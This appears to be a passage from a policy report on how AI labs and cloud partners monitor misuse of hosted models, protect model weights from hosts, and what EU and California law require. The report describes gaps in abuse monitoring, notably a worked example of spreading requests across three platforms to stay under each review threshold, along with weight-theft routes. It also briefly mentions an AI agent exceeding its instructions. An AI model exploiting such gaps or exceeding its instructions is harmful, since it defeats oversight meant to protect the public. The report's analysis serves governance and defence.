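On Bedrock, the engineer signs in through AWS. The usage policy and real-time classifiers still apply. *Covered Models*, Anthropic's list of models that need extra safeguards, promises that the company's policies "follow the model" onto other companies' clouds. AWS presumably runs the classifiers, since Anthropic can't enter the accounts that hold the model.

The insurance company can add another filter, Bedrock Guardrails, and choose how strict it is. AWS advertises that Guardrails blocks up to 88 percent of harmful content. The filter protects the company from embarrassing answers, but it doesn't stop a customer who wants harmful ones, because the customer controls the filter.

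If the company hasn't accepted the human review that Anthropic requires for Fable, AWS blocks the request. Otherwise AWS stores all the company's Fable traffic for up to 30 days and runs automated classifiers on it, and AWS staff may read what the classifiers flag. Anthropic receives none of this traffic. AWS may email the company about a suspected violation, and can suspend access if the company has broken the rules or doesn't reply.

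As of April 2026, AWS described abuse detection on Bedrock as fully automated, with no human review and no stored prompts. Labs might receive anonymised classifier results, but nothing that customers typed. AWS later added storage and human review for Fable to meet Anthropic's condition, but it still keeps nothing from Opus 4.8, for which Anthropic set no such condition. This is good evidence that a lab can get a large partner to monitor more closely, at least for a model that the partner badly wants to sell.

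Anthropic can also get a partner to switch a model off. On 12 June, three days after the launch, it asked AWS to revoke all users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic cited a US export control directive, so the episode doesn't show that AWS would revoke access over a safety concern alone. It also doesn't show that Anthropic could get AWS to cut off a single customer, which would be hard to request without seeing what that customer had done.

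### Google Cloud

On Google Cloud, an authorised employee must first accept the *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* on the insurance company's behalf. The addendum covers certain models from other companies, including every version of Claude Fable and GPT Astra. Google logs all prompts and answers for up to 30 days. Its employees may read flagged prompts and ask the customer for an explanation, and Google can suspend access.

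Google monitors its own models less closely than outside models, which is a little surprising because its 2025 safety framework concentrated on the models it develops. For ordinary Gemini models, it logs prompts only when a classifier finds something suspicious, although it may keep those for up to 90 days. Large customers with a separately negotiated master agreement are exempt by default. Google logs more for Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), a version apparently meant for security work, but customers with a master agreement are still exempt from human review.

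It is unclear whether Anthropic can see Google's logs. Google tells customers that they must share their Fable 5 data with Anthropic, while Anthropic says the data stays in Google Cloud. Google's statement may be out of date, since it is unchanged from Google Cloud's August text and doesn't mention Fable 5.1 or 5.2. But Google did change its description of who runs automated investigations, from only Google in August to "Google and Model Providers" by late November. Anthropic's software might be examining the logs inside Google's systems without sending copies to Anthropic, in which case both companies would be roughly right.

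Google also had to connect Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, a scheme for approved cybersecurity customers, to Google Cloud. It didn't work there in August but did by November. When approved customers use recent Opus and Sonnet models under the programme, Google logs all their traffic, which it doesn't do for other users of the same models.

### The two arrangements in Microsoft Foundry

Microsoft sells both Claude and OpenAI's models through Foundry, but only Anthropic stays involved with its models there. Microsoft handles identity and billing for Claude, while Anthropic runs the model, so a Fable request presumably goes through the same classifiers and reviewers as a direct request. InfoQ (2026) reported that flagged material can go to Anthropic's safety team even when a Claude model runs on Azure's machines.

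If the engineer chooses an OpenAI model, Microsoft runs the filters and sees the logs, though customers can adjust the filters' thresholds. When its algorithms find signs of abuse, Microsoft may select a sample of the customer's prompts and answers for review, usually by another AI model first and then by its own employees if necessary. In February 2025, it kept such data for up to 30 days, according to *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, a Microsoft employee's reply to a customer (Singh, 2025). OpenAI can't see any of this data. If Microsoft confirms abuse, it emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain, and may then suspend or end the customer's access.

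Customers with very sensitive data can apply to switch off the storage and human review. Automated checks may continue, but Microsoft has warned that they may be less accurate without people reviewing the results.

The table shows the normal arrangements in late November 2026, before any exemptions. "Presumably" marks inferences from who operates the service.

| | Claude Fable from Anthropic | Claude Fable on Bedrock | Claude Fable on Google Cloud | Claude Fable in Foundry | OpenAI's models in Foundry |
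|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the account | Anthropic | AWS | Google | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Real-time filters | Anthropic's classifiers | Anthropic's classifiers, presumably run by AWS | Anthropic's classifiers, presumably run by Google, and Google's own | Anthropic's classifiers | Microsoft's filters |
| Can the customer weaken them? | Only with approval | Only with approval, presumably | Only with approval, presumably | Only with approval, presumably | Partly, by adjusting thresholds |
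| What is stored | Everything, for 30 days; flagged material for longer | Everything, for up to 30 days | Everything, for up to 30 days | Everything, for 30 days | Material selected for human review, for up to 30 days (2025 figure) |
| Who reviews flagged use | Anthropic | AWS | Google; Anthropic's software may also check the logs | Anthropic | Microsoft |
| Does the lab see it? | Yes, with restrictions | No | The companies' accounts conflict | Yes, if flagged | No |
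| Who can block the customer | Anthropic | AWS | Google | Microsoft, through the account; Anthropic, presumably, through the model | Microsoft |

Partners can also treat the same model differently. Google logs every request to GPT Astra. For OpenAI's models on Bedrock, except the open-weight ones, AWS keeps only the traffic that its classifiers flag, and it mentions only automated checks on that traffic. AWS's record is therefore less useful for finding a pattern in requests that look harmless individually, which matters for a model with Astra's hacking ability. OpenAI may have judged both arrangements good enough, or it may have left the details to each cloud company.

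### A user on three platforms

Anthropic introduced the 30-day rule because some misuse is visible only across many requests. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts, so Anthropic needs stored data to connect them. According to Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026), Anthropic's September threat report described an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent passed tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

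Storing data helps only if one monitor has enough of it. Suppose each company reviews an account after ten suspicious requests in 30 days, and a user with three accounts sends 21 such requests to the same Claude model. The threshold is invented, and real systems presumably also consider how serious each request is.

| Platform | Who monitors it | Suspicious requests | Does the account reach ten? |
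|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own service | Anthropic | 7 | No |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | 7 | No |
| Google Cloud | Google | 7 | No |
| All three together | Nobody | 21 | It would |

If the user had sent everything to Anthropic from one account, Anthropic would have reviewed it before the halfway point. Instead, all three monitors work as designed and none reviews the user. If Anthropic's software can examine Google's logs, it could count 14 requests, enough for a review, but only if it also links the two accounts to the same person. Anonymised totals from AWS wouldn't help with that.

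Each company could lower its limit to seven, but that would flag many more innocent people. If one account in 1,000 reaches ten through ordinary security work and one in 100 reaches seven, a platform with 100,000 accounts would have to review 1,000 of these accounts instead of 100.

Cloud partners make this problem worse, because Anthropic would see everything people do with Claude if it sold the model only through its own service. The problem would exist even without partners, because a user could also divide the work between Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, and no lab would see all of it.

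### Why customers want the lab kept out

The cloud companies have good reason to limit what labs can see, because their customers insist on it. Many businesses had approved Bedrock on the understanding that prompts stayed with AWS. InfoQ reported that when AWS began sending Fable 5 data to Anthropic in June, the cloud security researcher Chris Farris argued that AWS had given up Bedrock's main value, its neutrality between customers and labs. One commenter from a healthcare organisation had a contract with AWS that covered patient data and asked whether Anthropic would sign one too.

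Anthropic heard similar objections from customers, many of whom must follow rules about who may see legal advice, drug-safety reports or confidential financial information. If they give another company access, they may have to notify all their own customers and rewrite contracts.

TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* reports that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 because of the 30-day rule. Microsoft was evidently less comfortable with this kind of monitoring when using the model than when selling it.

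Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public beta in November, customers keep stored conversations in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Automated systems search the conversations for signs of serious misuse. If they find any, they send the customer's security team a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or answers. Pogorelec reports that on Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data never leaves its environment. The safeguards aren't available on Foundry yet. OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August, according to The Stack.

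This should work well when an attacker has stolen an employee's password or an AI agent goes beyond its instructions, because the customer will want to know. It is weaker when the people running the customer's business misuse the model themselves. Anthropic limits that risk by deciding who is eligible and keeping the real-time classifiers on, and it can withdraw the arrangement. The new system also doesn't seem to solve the three-platform problem, since AWS and Google each keep the data in their own environments.

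In the meantime, AWS lets eligible customers use Fable without any data being stored through 31 December 2026. Anthropic had argued that it couldn't reliably detect the most sophisticated misuse without storing data, so it has knowingly accepted weaker detection for these customers for a few months. These customers are probably less likely than most to use the model for attacks, but criminals could gain access to it with passwords stolen from a customer such as a bank.

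Confidentiality is a strong reason to stop Anthropic from reading a bank's prompts, but a much weaker reason to stop AWS from telling Anthropic, without sharing the prompts, that it has suspended an account for trying to write malware. It isn't clear from the public documentation whether AWS reports such suspensions to Anthropic.

### What the documentation can't show

The documentation contains almost nothing about how well the companies carry out these steps. For instance, AWS reserves the right to review flagged Fable traffic but does not disclose how much of it anyone reads, how quickly, or whether the reviewers know enough biology to recognise a dangerous request. AWS's 88 percent figure for Guardrails is a maximum for harmful content in general, so it is of little use for judging performance on weapons or hacking.

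Nobody has published a comparison of the same classifiers on different clouds, either. Anthropic's statement that the safeguards are consistent could be true whether every platform gets a fix within an hour or a partner installs it weeks after Anthropic updates its own service.

Anthropic requires companies to keep Fable data for at least 30 days, while AWS and Google promise to keep it for no more than 30 days. Both can be true only if the partners delete the data at exactly 30 days. The mismatch is probably loose drafting, but an outsider can't tell whether the engineers treated 30 days as a minimum or a maximum.

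## Whether model weights are protected from the partner that hosts them

A partner that hosts a lab's model has the weights on its machines, and a thief who copied them would escape even perfect monitoring of the partner's customers. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (November 2025), Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic had promised to protect Claude from theft by its own cloud partners and probably hadn't done so. Two people at Anthropic disagreed, mainly because they understood the promise differently.

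### Habryka's argument

The promise came from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). For models that needed its ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic undertook to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Habryka's argument has five premises:

1. Anthropic listed "corporate espionage teams" among the attackers it would protect against.
2. That includes any such teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, because none of the policy's exceptions covers them.
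3. Claude's weights are in many of these companies' ordinary data centres.
4. A senior executive at one of the companies could give a team physical access to the machines.
5. With that access, a competent team could probably obtain the weights.

He concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. He didn't think this was especially reckless, and he was unsure whether better security at Anthropic would be good for the world, partly because labs might race less if rivals could steal their work. But he wanted the policy to constrain what Anthropic does.

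Habryka supported the third premise by pointing to the platforms where the cloud companies sold Claude. This is good evidence for Bedrock, where AWS holds the model itself. It is weaker evidence for Microsoft, since only some of the Claude models sold through Foundry run on Azure's machines. Because the argument requires only one host, this weakens it only slightly.

Habryka also suspected, with little confidence, that Microsoft's data centres were less secure than Amazon's or Google's. If so, a wider range of outside attackers might be able to reach Claude's weights there.

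### Anthropic's replies

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extended its ASL-3 protections to every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. He said he couldn't discuss specific partnerships.

His answer fits Anthropic's May 2025 report on its ASL-3 protections. Anthropic said there that partners "must implement equivalent security controls", including audit logs, penetration testing, protections against insider threats and approval of access for model deployments. This is an unusually direct public statement of partners' security duties, which are presumably also in their contracts with Anthropic.

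However, the partner operates these controls. They should help stop a rogue technician at Amazon, because Amazon wants to catch one too. They are much weaker protection against a decision by Amazon's leaders, since the people who run the controls work for those leaders.

Habryka asked Clinton whether he meant that the hosts could not extract the weights even with support from senior executives. If so, Habryka would accept that Anthropic was keeping its promise. By Habryka's account, Clinton replied briefly that a May 2025 change to the policy had dealt with the concern. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, said that the change put this threat outside the policy's scope.

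Both replies can be true, but the second makes the first less reassuring. Even if Anthropic applies the same standard on every cloud, that standard might not cover theft by a host's leadership.

Before version 2.2, Anthropic's policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, defined as those who have persistent access, or can request temporary access, to "systems that process model weights". Anthropic still promised to guard against basic insiders, who have neither kind of access. Habryka's second premise therefore depends on whether an Amazon executive counts as an insider.

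### Who counts as an insider

Habryka took "insiders" to mean people who work for Anthropic, perhaps including contractors. Karnofsky took it to mean people with authorised access, whoever employs them. The policy's wording also allows a third reading, in which anyone with access to the machines is an insider. The table shows whom Anthropic promised to protect against under each reading.

| Possible thief | Insiders work for Anthropic | Insiders have access to the machines | Insiders have authorised access to the weights |
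|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic engineer with access to the weights | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Cloud technician who maintains the machines but has no right to the weights | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Cloud executive who has no right to the weights but can order access to the machines | Covered | Probably not covered | Covered |
| Espionage team at a company that doesn't host Claude | Covered | Covered | Covered |

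The policy's wording mostly supports Habryka's reading. Anthropic attached its definition of insiders to the words "internal employees" and dealt with partners' environments in a separate clause. It justified the May change by referring to "the relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft". Habryka had also discussed the policy with roughly five to fifteen people, many with some security background, and found Karnofsky's reading idiosyncratic. He also cited chatbots that agreed with him, which adds little support.

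Karnofsky's reading is closer to how security specialists often use the word "insider". He pointed to a definition from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is based on authorised access. Grouping people by access is sensible because a contractor is as hard to guard against as an employee with the same access.

They also disagreed about how many people the exception covered. Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, when he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partners had authorised access to the weights, and thought most of those covered worked at Anthropic. They were partly counting different people, since Habryka included those who could get to the machines. Neither had a published count to work from.

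Karnofsky later said that he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and wasn't sure why the policy referred to "systems that process model weights". If only people with authorised access to the weights count as insiders, a cloud executive without that access isn't one, and the exception doesn't cover a theft that the executive orders. If access to the machines is enough, the exception probably covers the executive, but it also covers many technicians, which makes the promise much weaker than most readers would have assumed.

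An exception that covered a large share of technical staff would also make it harder to believe that Anthropic was well protected against criminals. Another commenter pointed out that criminals often break in by hacking an insider and using that person's access.

The policy had another exception that might help Anthropic, for about ten non-state actors with state-level resources that were "capable of developing novel attack chains" using unknown software flaws. Habryka replied that a host wouldn't need such an attack and that the list would have to be longer than ten if it included Amazon and Google. His second point is fair, but the exception depends on what an attacker is capable of, and Google is surely capable of such an attack. Anthropic's reason for the exception, that the model would add little to such actors' ability to do harm, also applies fairly well to a giant technology company.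 Even so, a reader would expect a promise about corporate espionage to cover the technology companies with the most to gain.

The disagreement is therefore mainly about the second premise. Habryka's reading seems to fit what Anthropic told the public better, though Anthropic may well have meant something narrower. A formal breach would be hard to prove, because the policy let the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive settle unintended ambiguities.

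The fifth premise, about whether a team could obtain the weights, is decisive only if the promise covers the host. Karnofsky guessed that it would be quite difficult for people without authorised access, but he wasn't confident. Habryka thought a skilled team could do it. Neither had public evidence about the protections on the machines that run Claude.

### How likely such a theft is

Habryka thought a theft was unlikely. He estimated about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable espionage team, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year.

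He also described a near future in which Microsoft might find the risk worthwhile. If 30% of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, and stealing Claude made Microsoft 10 percentage points more likely to have it, the theft would be worth about 3% of the company's value (0.30 × 0.10). If the chance of getting caught were 10%, the theft would pay on average only if getting caught cost Microsoft less than 30% of its value (0.03 ÷ 0.10).

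That calculation leaves out the risk of prison for the executives. The entrepreneur Max Hodak, who argued with Habryka on Twitter, thought there was almost no chance that Microsoft had a team attacking its own US customers. Habryka replied that executives sometimes commit serious crimes under pressure, citing Volkswagen's emissions fraud.

Hodak is probably right that the chance is small. But Anthropic promised a level of resistance to certain attackers, with no exception for those who seemed unlikely to try.

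Karnofsky had a better argument for worrying less about hosts. For models at this level, he worried mainly about individuals and small terrorist groups, and thought it was enough to stop most opportunistic attackers. A cloud company that stole Claude would presumably use it to improve its own products, which would be bad for Anthropic but much less dangerous than making a biological weapon. This argument was reasonable for the models of 2025 but is less convincing for a model with the hacking ability of Claude Mythos.

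There is some evidence that individual workers at suppliers are a more immediate problem than executives. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an access key that worked on Mythos Preview, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is. They had access to the model for about two weeks but did not get the weights.

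### RAND's security levels

The US research organisation RAND proposed a common security scale in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level describes the attackers that a system should usually be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or attack many targets at once |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-level hacking organisations in their ordinary operations |
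| SL5 | The most capable of those organisations, when the target is a top priority |

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard treats criminal groups much as RAND's SL3 does. But reducing insider risk is a key goal of SL3, while ASL-3 excludes the insiders with the most access. RAND's report doesn't make clear who counts as an insider. One participant in the debate found the phrase "insider threats (e.g., company employees)" in it, which could include other people, although the report mentions only employees almost everywhere else.

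The scale also fits hosts poorly because it ranks attackers mostly by skill and resources, while a cloud company already controls the building, the machines and much of the software. Even if a lab reached SL4 in its own offices, its weights could still be exposed through a host with weaker security.

### How confidential computing works

Companies routinely encrypt files in storage and while sending them, but a computer normally has to decrypt a model to run it. Confidential computing is a set of hardware features for protecting the model during that stage as well. For a lab and a host, it has three main parts:

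- **Encrypted memory.** The processor keeps the contents of memory scrambled and holds the key itself, so the host's administrators can't read the weights with their normal tools. For a large AI model, the specialised AI chips need this protection too.
- **Proof of what is running.** The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software that it has loaded, a process called attestation. The lab compares it with the fingerprint of a version it has approved. If the host changes the software, the fingerprint changes.
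- **Controlled keys.** The lab delivers the weights in encrypted form and releases the decryption key only to machines with the right fingerprint.

Suppose Anthropic sent an encrypted copy of Claude to a cloud company and kept control of the keys. The host could run the approved software and sell access to it. If someone at the host installed a version that could export the weights, it wouldn't get the key. Anthropic could also stop issuing keys, which would prevent new machines from running the model.

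This would give the lab good evidence about the software, and the lab would need to trust far fewer people at the host. It would still depend on the approved software having no serious flaws, and on the chip resisting attack by someone who has held it for a long time. It would also have to trust the chip's maker, which is a weakness when Amazon or Google both designs the chip and hosts the model.

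Whether model weights are protected from the host depends mostly on who controls the encryption keys. If the host manages the keys and approves the software, the technology mainly protects the host from its own staff.

In the debate with Habryka, a commenter cited AWS's Nitro System, hardware and software designed so that even AWS's most privileged staff cannot access customers' data. NCC Group, a security company, reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine AWS's claims. This is a strong argument against the idea that a data centre manager could simply walk up to a machine and take what is on it.

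Nitro probably helps Anthropic most when Anthropic rents the machines and runs Claude itself. On Bedrock, the Bedrock team owns the model's account and can still decide what software runs in it, even if technicians are kept out. AWS has described a similar no-access design for Mantle, its newer software for running models on Bedrock, and that design may reduce this weakness. It isn't clear whether Anthropic holds any of the keys.

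Habryka replied that data centre hardware could not yet withstand unlimited physical access. He cited a paper in which Anthropic explained what secure hosting would require, and took it as a sign that Anthropic's hosts fell short. His suspicion is reasonable, but a lab can also publicly recommend a measure that its main hosts have already adopted or are adopting.

### When the partner also has a licence

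Confidential computing is much less useful against a partner that has a right to the weights. Microsoft's licence, for example, covers the weights of OpenAI's models. If the licence entitles Microsoft to a usable copy, OpenAI can't treat Microsoft's possession of one as theft.

Encryption would still protect that copy from criminals and unauthorised Microsoft employees, but it would not prevent Microsoft from fine-tuning the model badly or putting it in a product with weak filters, if the licence allowed either. OpenAI could in principle release decryption keys only to software that included agreed filters, but Microsoft would have to accept that limit on its rights.

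The same applies to Apple, if it has the access to Gemini that The Information reported. Google would then rely mostly on its contract with Apple, because security controls can't keep out a company that is authorized to have access.

### What Anthropic has changed since

Habryka most wanted Anthropic to add an explicit exception for major cloud companies to its policy. Failing that, he suggested that it replace the word "insider", or at least define it clearly. Karnofsky said he would argue for some clarification in the next version of the policy.

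Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026, which removed the disputed passage. In that month's Risk Report, Anthropic again said that it protected ASL-3 weights against corporate espionage, and again excluded insiders with access to "systems that process model weights" from that claim. The report's account of weight security still left open whether a host's staff were insiders. This mattered in practice because the report listed Claude Opus 4.6, an ASL-3 model, as available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

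The report described ten security controls, several of which concern Anthropic's own staff. For example, a second employee must approve access to the weights, and employees' devices can run only approved software. These controls help against a thief who has stolen an engineer's password, but they would do little to restrain the company that operates the data centre. Another control stops anyone from writing the weights to unapproved cloud storage, but it depends partly on the host because Anthropic enforces it with the cloud's own tools.

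Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends security roughly equal to SL4 for models that could help a well-resourced team develop new biological weapons, or that could automate AI research. The recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting them on its own. For models that could automate AI research, it also recommends protection against "malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access". "Other insiders" suggests a group wider than employees, which is closer to Karnofsky's reading, but the controls that follow mention only employees and contractors.

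For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic says that companies under a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights. Such a regime could eventually justify trusting Amazon or Google as hosts. Until then, the same reasoning suggests that a lab should treat its hosts as possible thieves, at least for its most capable models.

Anthropic has also promised research projects on much stronger security against the world's best-resourced attackers. In April 2026 it said it had launched these projects and set more detailed goals for them. This research could make security depend less on a host's good intentions, but much work remains between launching the projects and protecting every machine that runs Claude.

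According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic was warning by August that its weights were becoming harder to protect as it added computing from providers with "uneven security maturity". This partly supports Habryka's suspicion that some hosts are weaker than others, though the summary doesn't name the weaker ones. Anthropic still excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats it claimed to protect against, and said that no leading lab could yet stop them or the most capable state attackers. It again listed ten controls but redacted its caveats on six, without indicating which six, so readers can't tell whether any of the caveats concerns a cloud partner.

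## What the law requires of a partner

The three main laws on the most capable AI models are the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. All three put their safety duties mainly on the company that trained the model. A partner that hosts a lab's model or sells it unchanged has very few duties under any of them. A partner that fine-tunes a model takes on a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning uses a very large amount of computing power. The EU and California rules already apply, while New York's take effect on 1 January 2027.

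### Who counts as a provider in the EU

The AI Act separates models from systems. GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose AI model, and Copilot is a system that contains a model. The duties on severe risks apply to models and fall on the model's provider. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as a company that develops a model, or has one developed for it, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. It defines placing a model on the market as supplying it commercially in the EU for the first time, whether or not anyone pays.

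All providers of general-purpose models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and most must also document the model and give information to companies that build on it. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the EU presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The current flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google almost certainly exceed that threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of models with systemic risk must test them, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure from attack.

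The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give examples of who counts as a model's provider. A company that uploads its model to another company's online repository is the provider, and so is a company that supplies its model to another company in the EU to build a product on. None of the examples covers a cloud company selling access to someone else's model, but Amazon's position on Bedrock is close to the repository's. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

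OpenAI is therefore very likely the provider of Astra when Amazon sells it in Europe. OpenAI's duties may also start before any customer can use the model, since supplying it to Amazon in the EU could count as placing it on the market. The law is clearer on this than OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which doesn't specify whether giving a model to a partner counts as deployment.

Selling access to another company's model doesn't seem to bring any model-level duty. The Act's definitions of importer and distributor cover AI systems and don't mention models. Even if a regulator argued that Bedrock is itself a system, the Act's duties for distributors concern high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, and consist largely of checking the provider's paperwork. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, those duties don't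 start until December 2027 at the earliest.

A partner can become a model's provider if it has a lab develop the model for it and then releases it under its own name. Microsoft hasn't done this with the OpenAI models on Azure, because OpenAI developed them for itself and they keep its name. Apple's case is harder, because it will presumably release its Gemini-based models under its own brand. If Google develops those models on Apple's behalf, Apple is their provider. If Apple itself makes smaller models from Gemini through distillation, it might count as the developer of new models or as having modified Google's. The European Commission (2025) admits that distillation makes it difficult to tell where one model ends.

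The Act can also apply to models that a lab never sells. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that an in-house model is out of scope. The Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include using it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. If OpenAI gave Microsoft an internal-only model and Microsoft used it to run part of Azure for European customers, OpenAI could have the full set of duties for a model that neither company had announced.

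### Products that contain a lab's model

When Microsoft builds an OpenAI model into Copilot, it becomes a "downstream provider", the Act's term for a company that integrates a model into its own system. OpenAI remains responsible for the model, and Microsoft is responsible for the system. Most duties for systems have little to do with weapons or hacking. For example, Microsoft has to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, and it would have to meet the high-risk rules if it sold Copilot for screening job applicants.

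The July amendment comes closer to requiring safeguards from the partner, though for a different kind of harm. It bans AI systems made to generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of people without their consent. It also bans systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate such material if the provider hasn't taken reasonable measures to prevent it, which could include filters, refusal training and abuse detection. Microsoft therefore has its own legal duty to stop Copilot from making these images, even though OpenAI trained the model. EU legislators could presumably have written a similar rule for help with biological weapons, but they left that risk to the model's provider.

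The amendment also splits supervision when unrelated companies develop the model and the system built on it. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has sole charge of most systems built by the model's developer or by a company in the same corporate group. It therefore supervises both ChatGPT and the model inside it. Microsoft and OpenAI are presumably separate groups, so national authorities supervise Copilot while the AI Office supervises OpenAI's model. As an exception, the AI Office also supervises systems inside very large search engines and online platforms, which probably include Copilot in Bing. If Copilot in Word gave someone dangerous help, two regulators might have to work out whether the fault lay in OpenAI's training or Microsoft's filters.

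In one unusual case, a partner that builds a product becomes the provider of the model as well. Suppose OpenAI first supplies a model to Microsoft in the United States and clearly excludes any use in the EU. If Microsoft puts the model into a product and launches it in the EU anyway, the Commission would treat Microsoft as the model's provider, with all the duties that OpenAI would have had. This is the only part of the guidelines that directly addresses a partner releasing a model where the lab didn't want it. The rule covers partners that integrate the model into a system, so a partner that only sold access might argue that it doesn't apply to them.

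### Fine-tuning and the Code of Practice

A partner that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is fine-tuning that uses more than a third of the original training compute. Microsoft later adopted this rule in its own framework. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications would be that large.

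The compute indicator is narrower than the principle behind it, because light tuning that removes a model's refusals could plausibly change its systemic risk. A strict regulator could say that the principle covers such tuning, since the compute figure is only "indicative". In its FAQ, however, the Commission describes the one-third rule as the test itself and reassures businesses that most fine-tuning won't make them providers. A partner's lawyers would have good reason to rely on the FAQ.

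The Commission justifies the threshold on the grounds that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how changes above it will affect systemic risk. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller changes. If so, OpenAI's risk assessment ought to consider what happens if Microsoft tunes the model lightly and weakens its refusals, and OpenAI would need to know what kinds of tuning Microsoft does.

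A partner above the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, so the partner must notify the Commission and take on the testing, risk, incident and security duties.

Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Its safety and security chapter is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *GPAI Code of Practice*. In the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories recognise that it is important to cooperate with licensees, downstream modifiers and downstream providers when they assess and reduce risks, and that this may involve agreements to share information. This describes well what a lab and a cloud company need to do, but recognising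 its importance does not commit them to doing it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have signed the Code, but as providers of their own models.

The provider's duties last for the model's entire lifecycle, including while customers are using it. For a model on Bedrock, this means that the lab must keep assessing risks in a service it can't see into and ensure adequate security for physical infrastructure that belongs to AWS. The lab can do this only through its contract, which may be one reason Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent security controls. Like Anthropic's policy, the Act leaves unclear whether "adequate" security includes protection from the host's own executives.

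### California's SB 53

SB 53, also called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Foundation models are general models that people can adapt to many tasks. A frontier developer is a company that has trained such a large model or started to, according to Mayer Brown (2025). A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

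Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share its owner. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* suggests that they could include major investors. That would depend on whether the investor has control, and it's doubtful that Microsoft's stake of about 27 percent in OpenAI gives it control. Being an affiliate makes little practical difference for a partner, because its revenue counts towards the developer's total but it doesn't take on the developer's duties. Counting affiliates' revenue mainly stops a giant company from avoiding the law by training its models in a small subsidiary.

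Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. The report covers basics such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report, and must publish and follow a safety framework. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which apply to large developers and can reach $1 million per violation.

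Under SB 53, deploying a model means making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Delivering Astra to Amazon fits that definition well, so OpenAI's report would be due by the handover. The law makes an exception when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company might claim this exception for a trial like the one Microsoft ran in India in 2022, but the argument would be weak if members of the public were using the model without knowing it.

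A host has no duties under SB 53 unless it is also a frontier developer, and the same seems true of a company that sells a model unchanged or builds it into a product. But Google has surely trained a model above the law's threshold, and Amazon and Microsoft probably have too. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the reporting duty as applying to a frontier developer "deploying a new frontier model". That wording isn't explicitly limited to models the developer trained. Read literally, it could require Amazon to publish a report on Astra before selling it on Bedrock.

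Legislators probably didn't intend the literal reading. The framework duty covers "the large frontier developer's frontier models", which most naturally means the ones it trained, and it would be odd for the reporting duty to cover more than that. Astra might also no longer be "new" by the time Amazon sells it. The literal reading is stronger if Microsoft releases an OpenAI model before OpenAI does, or tunes one so much that it counts as substantially modified. No court seems to have considered the question.

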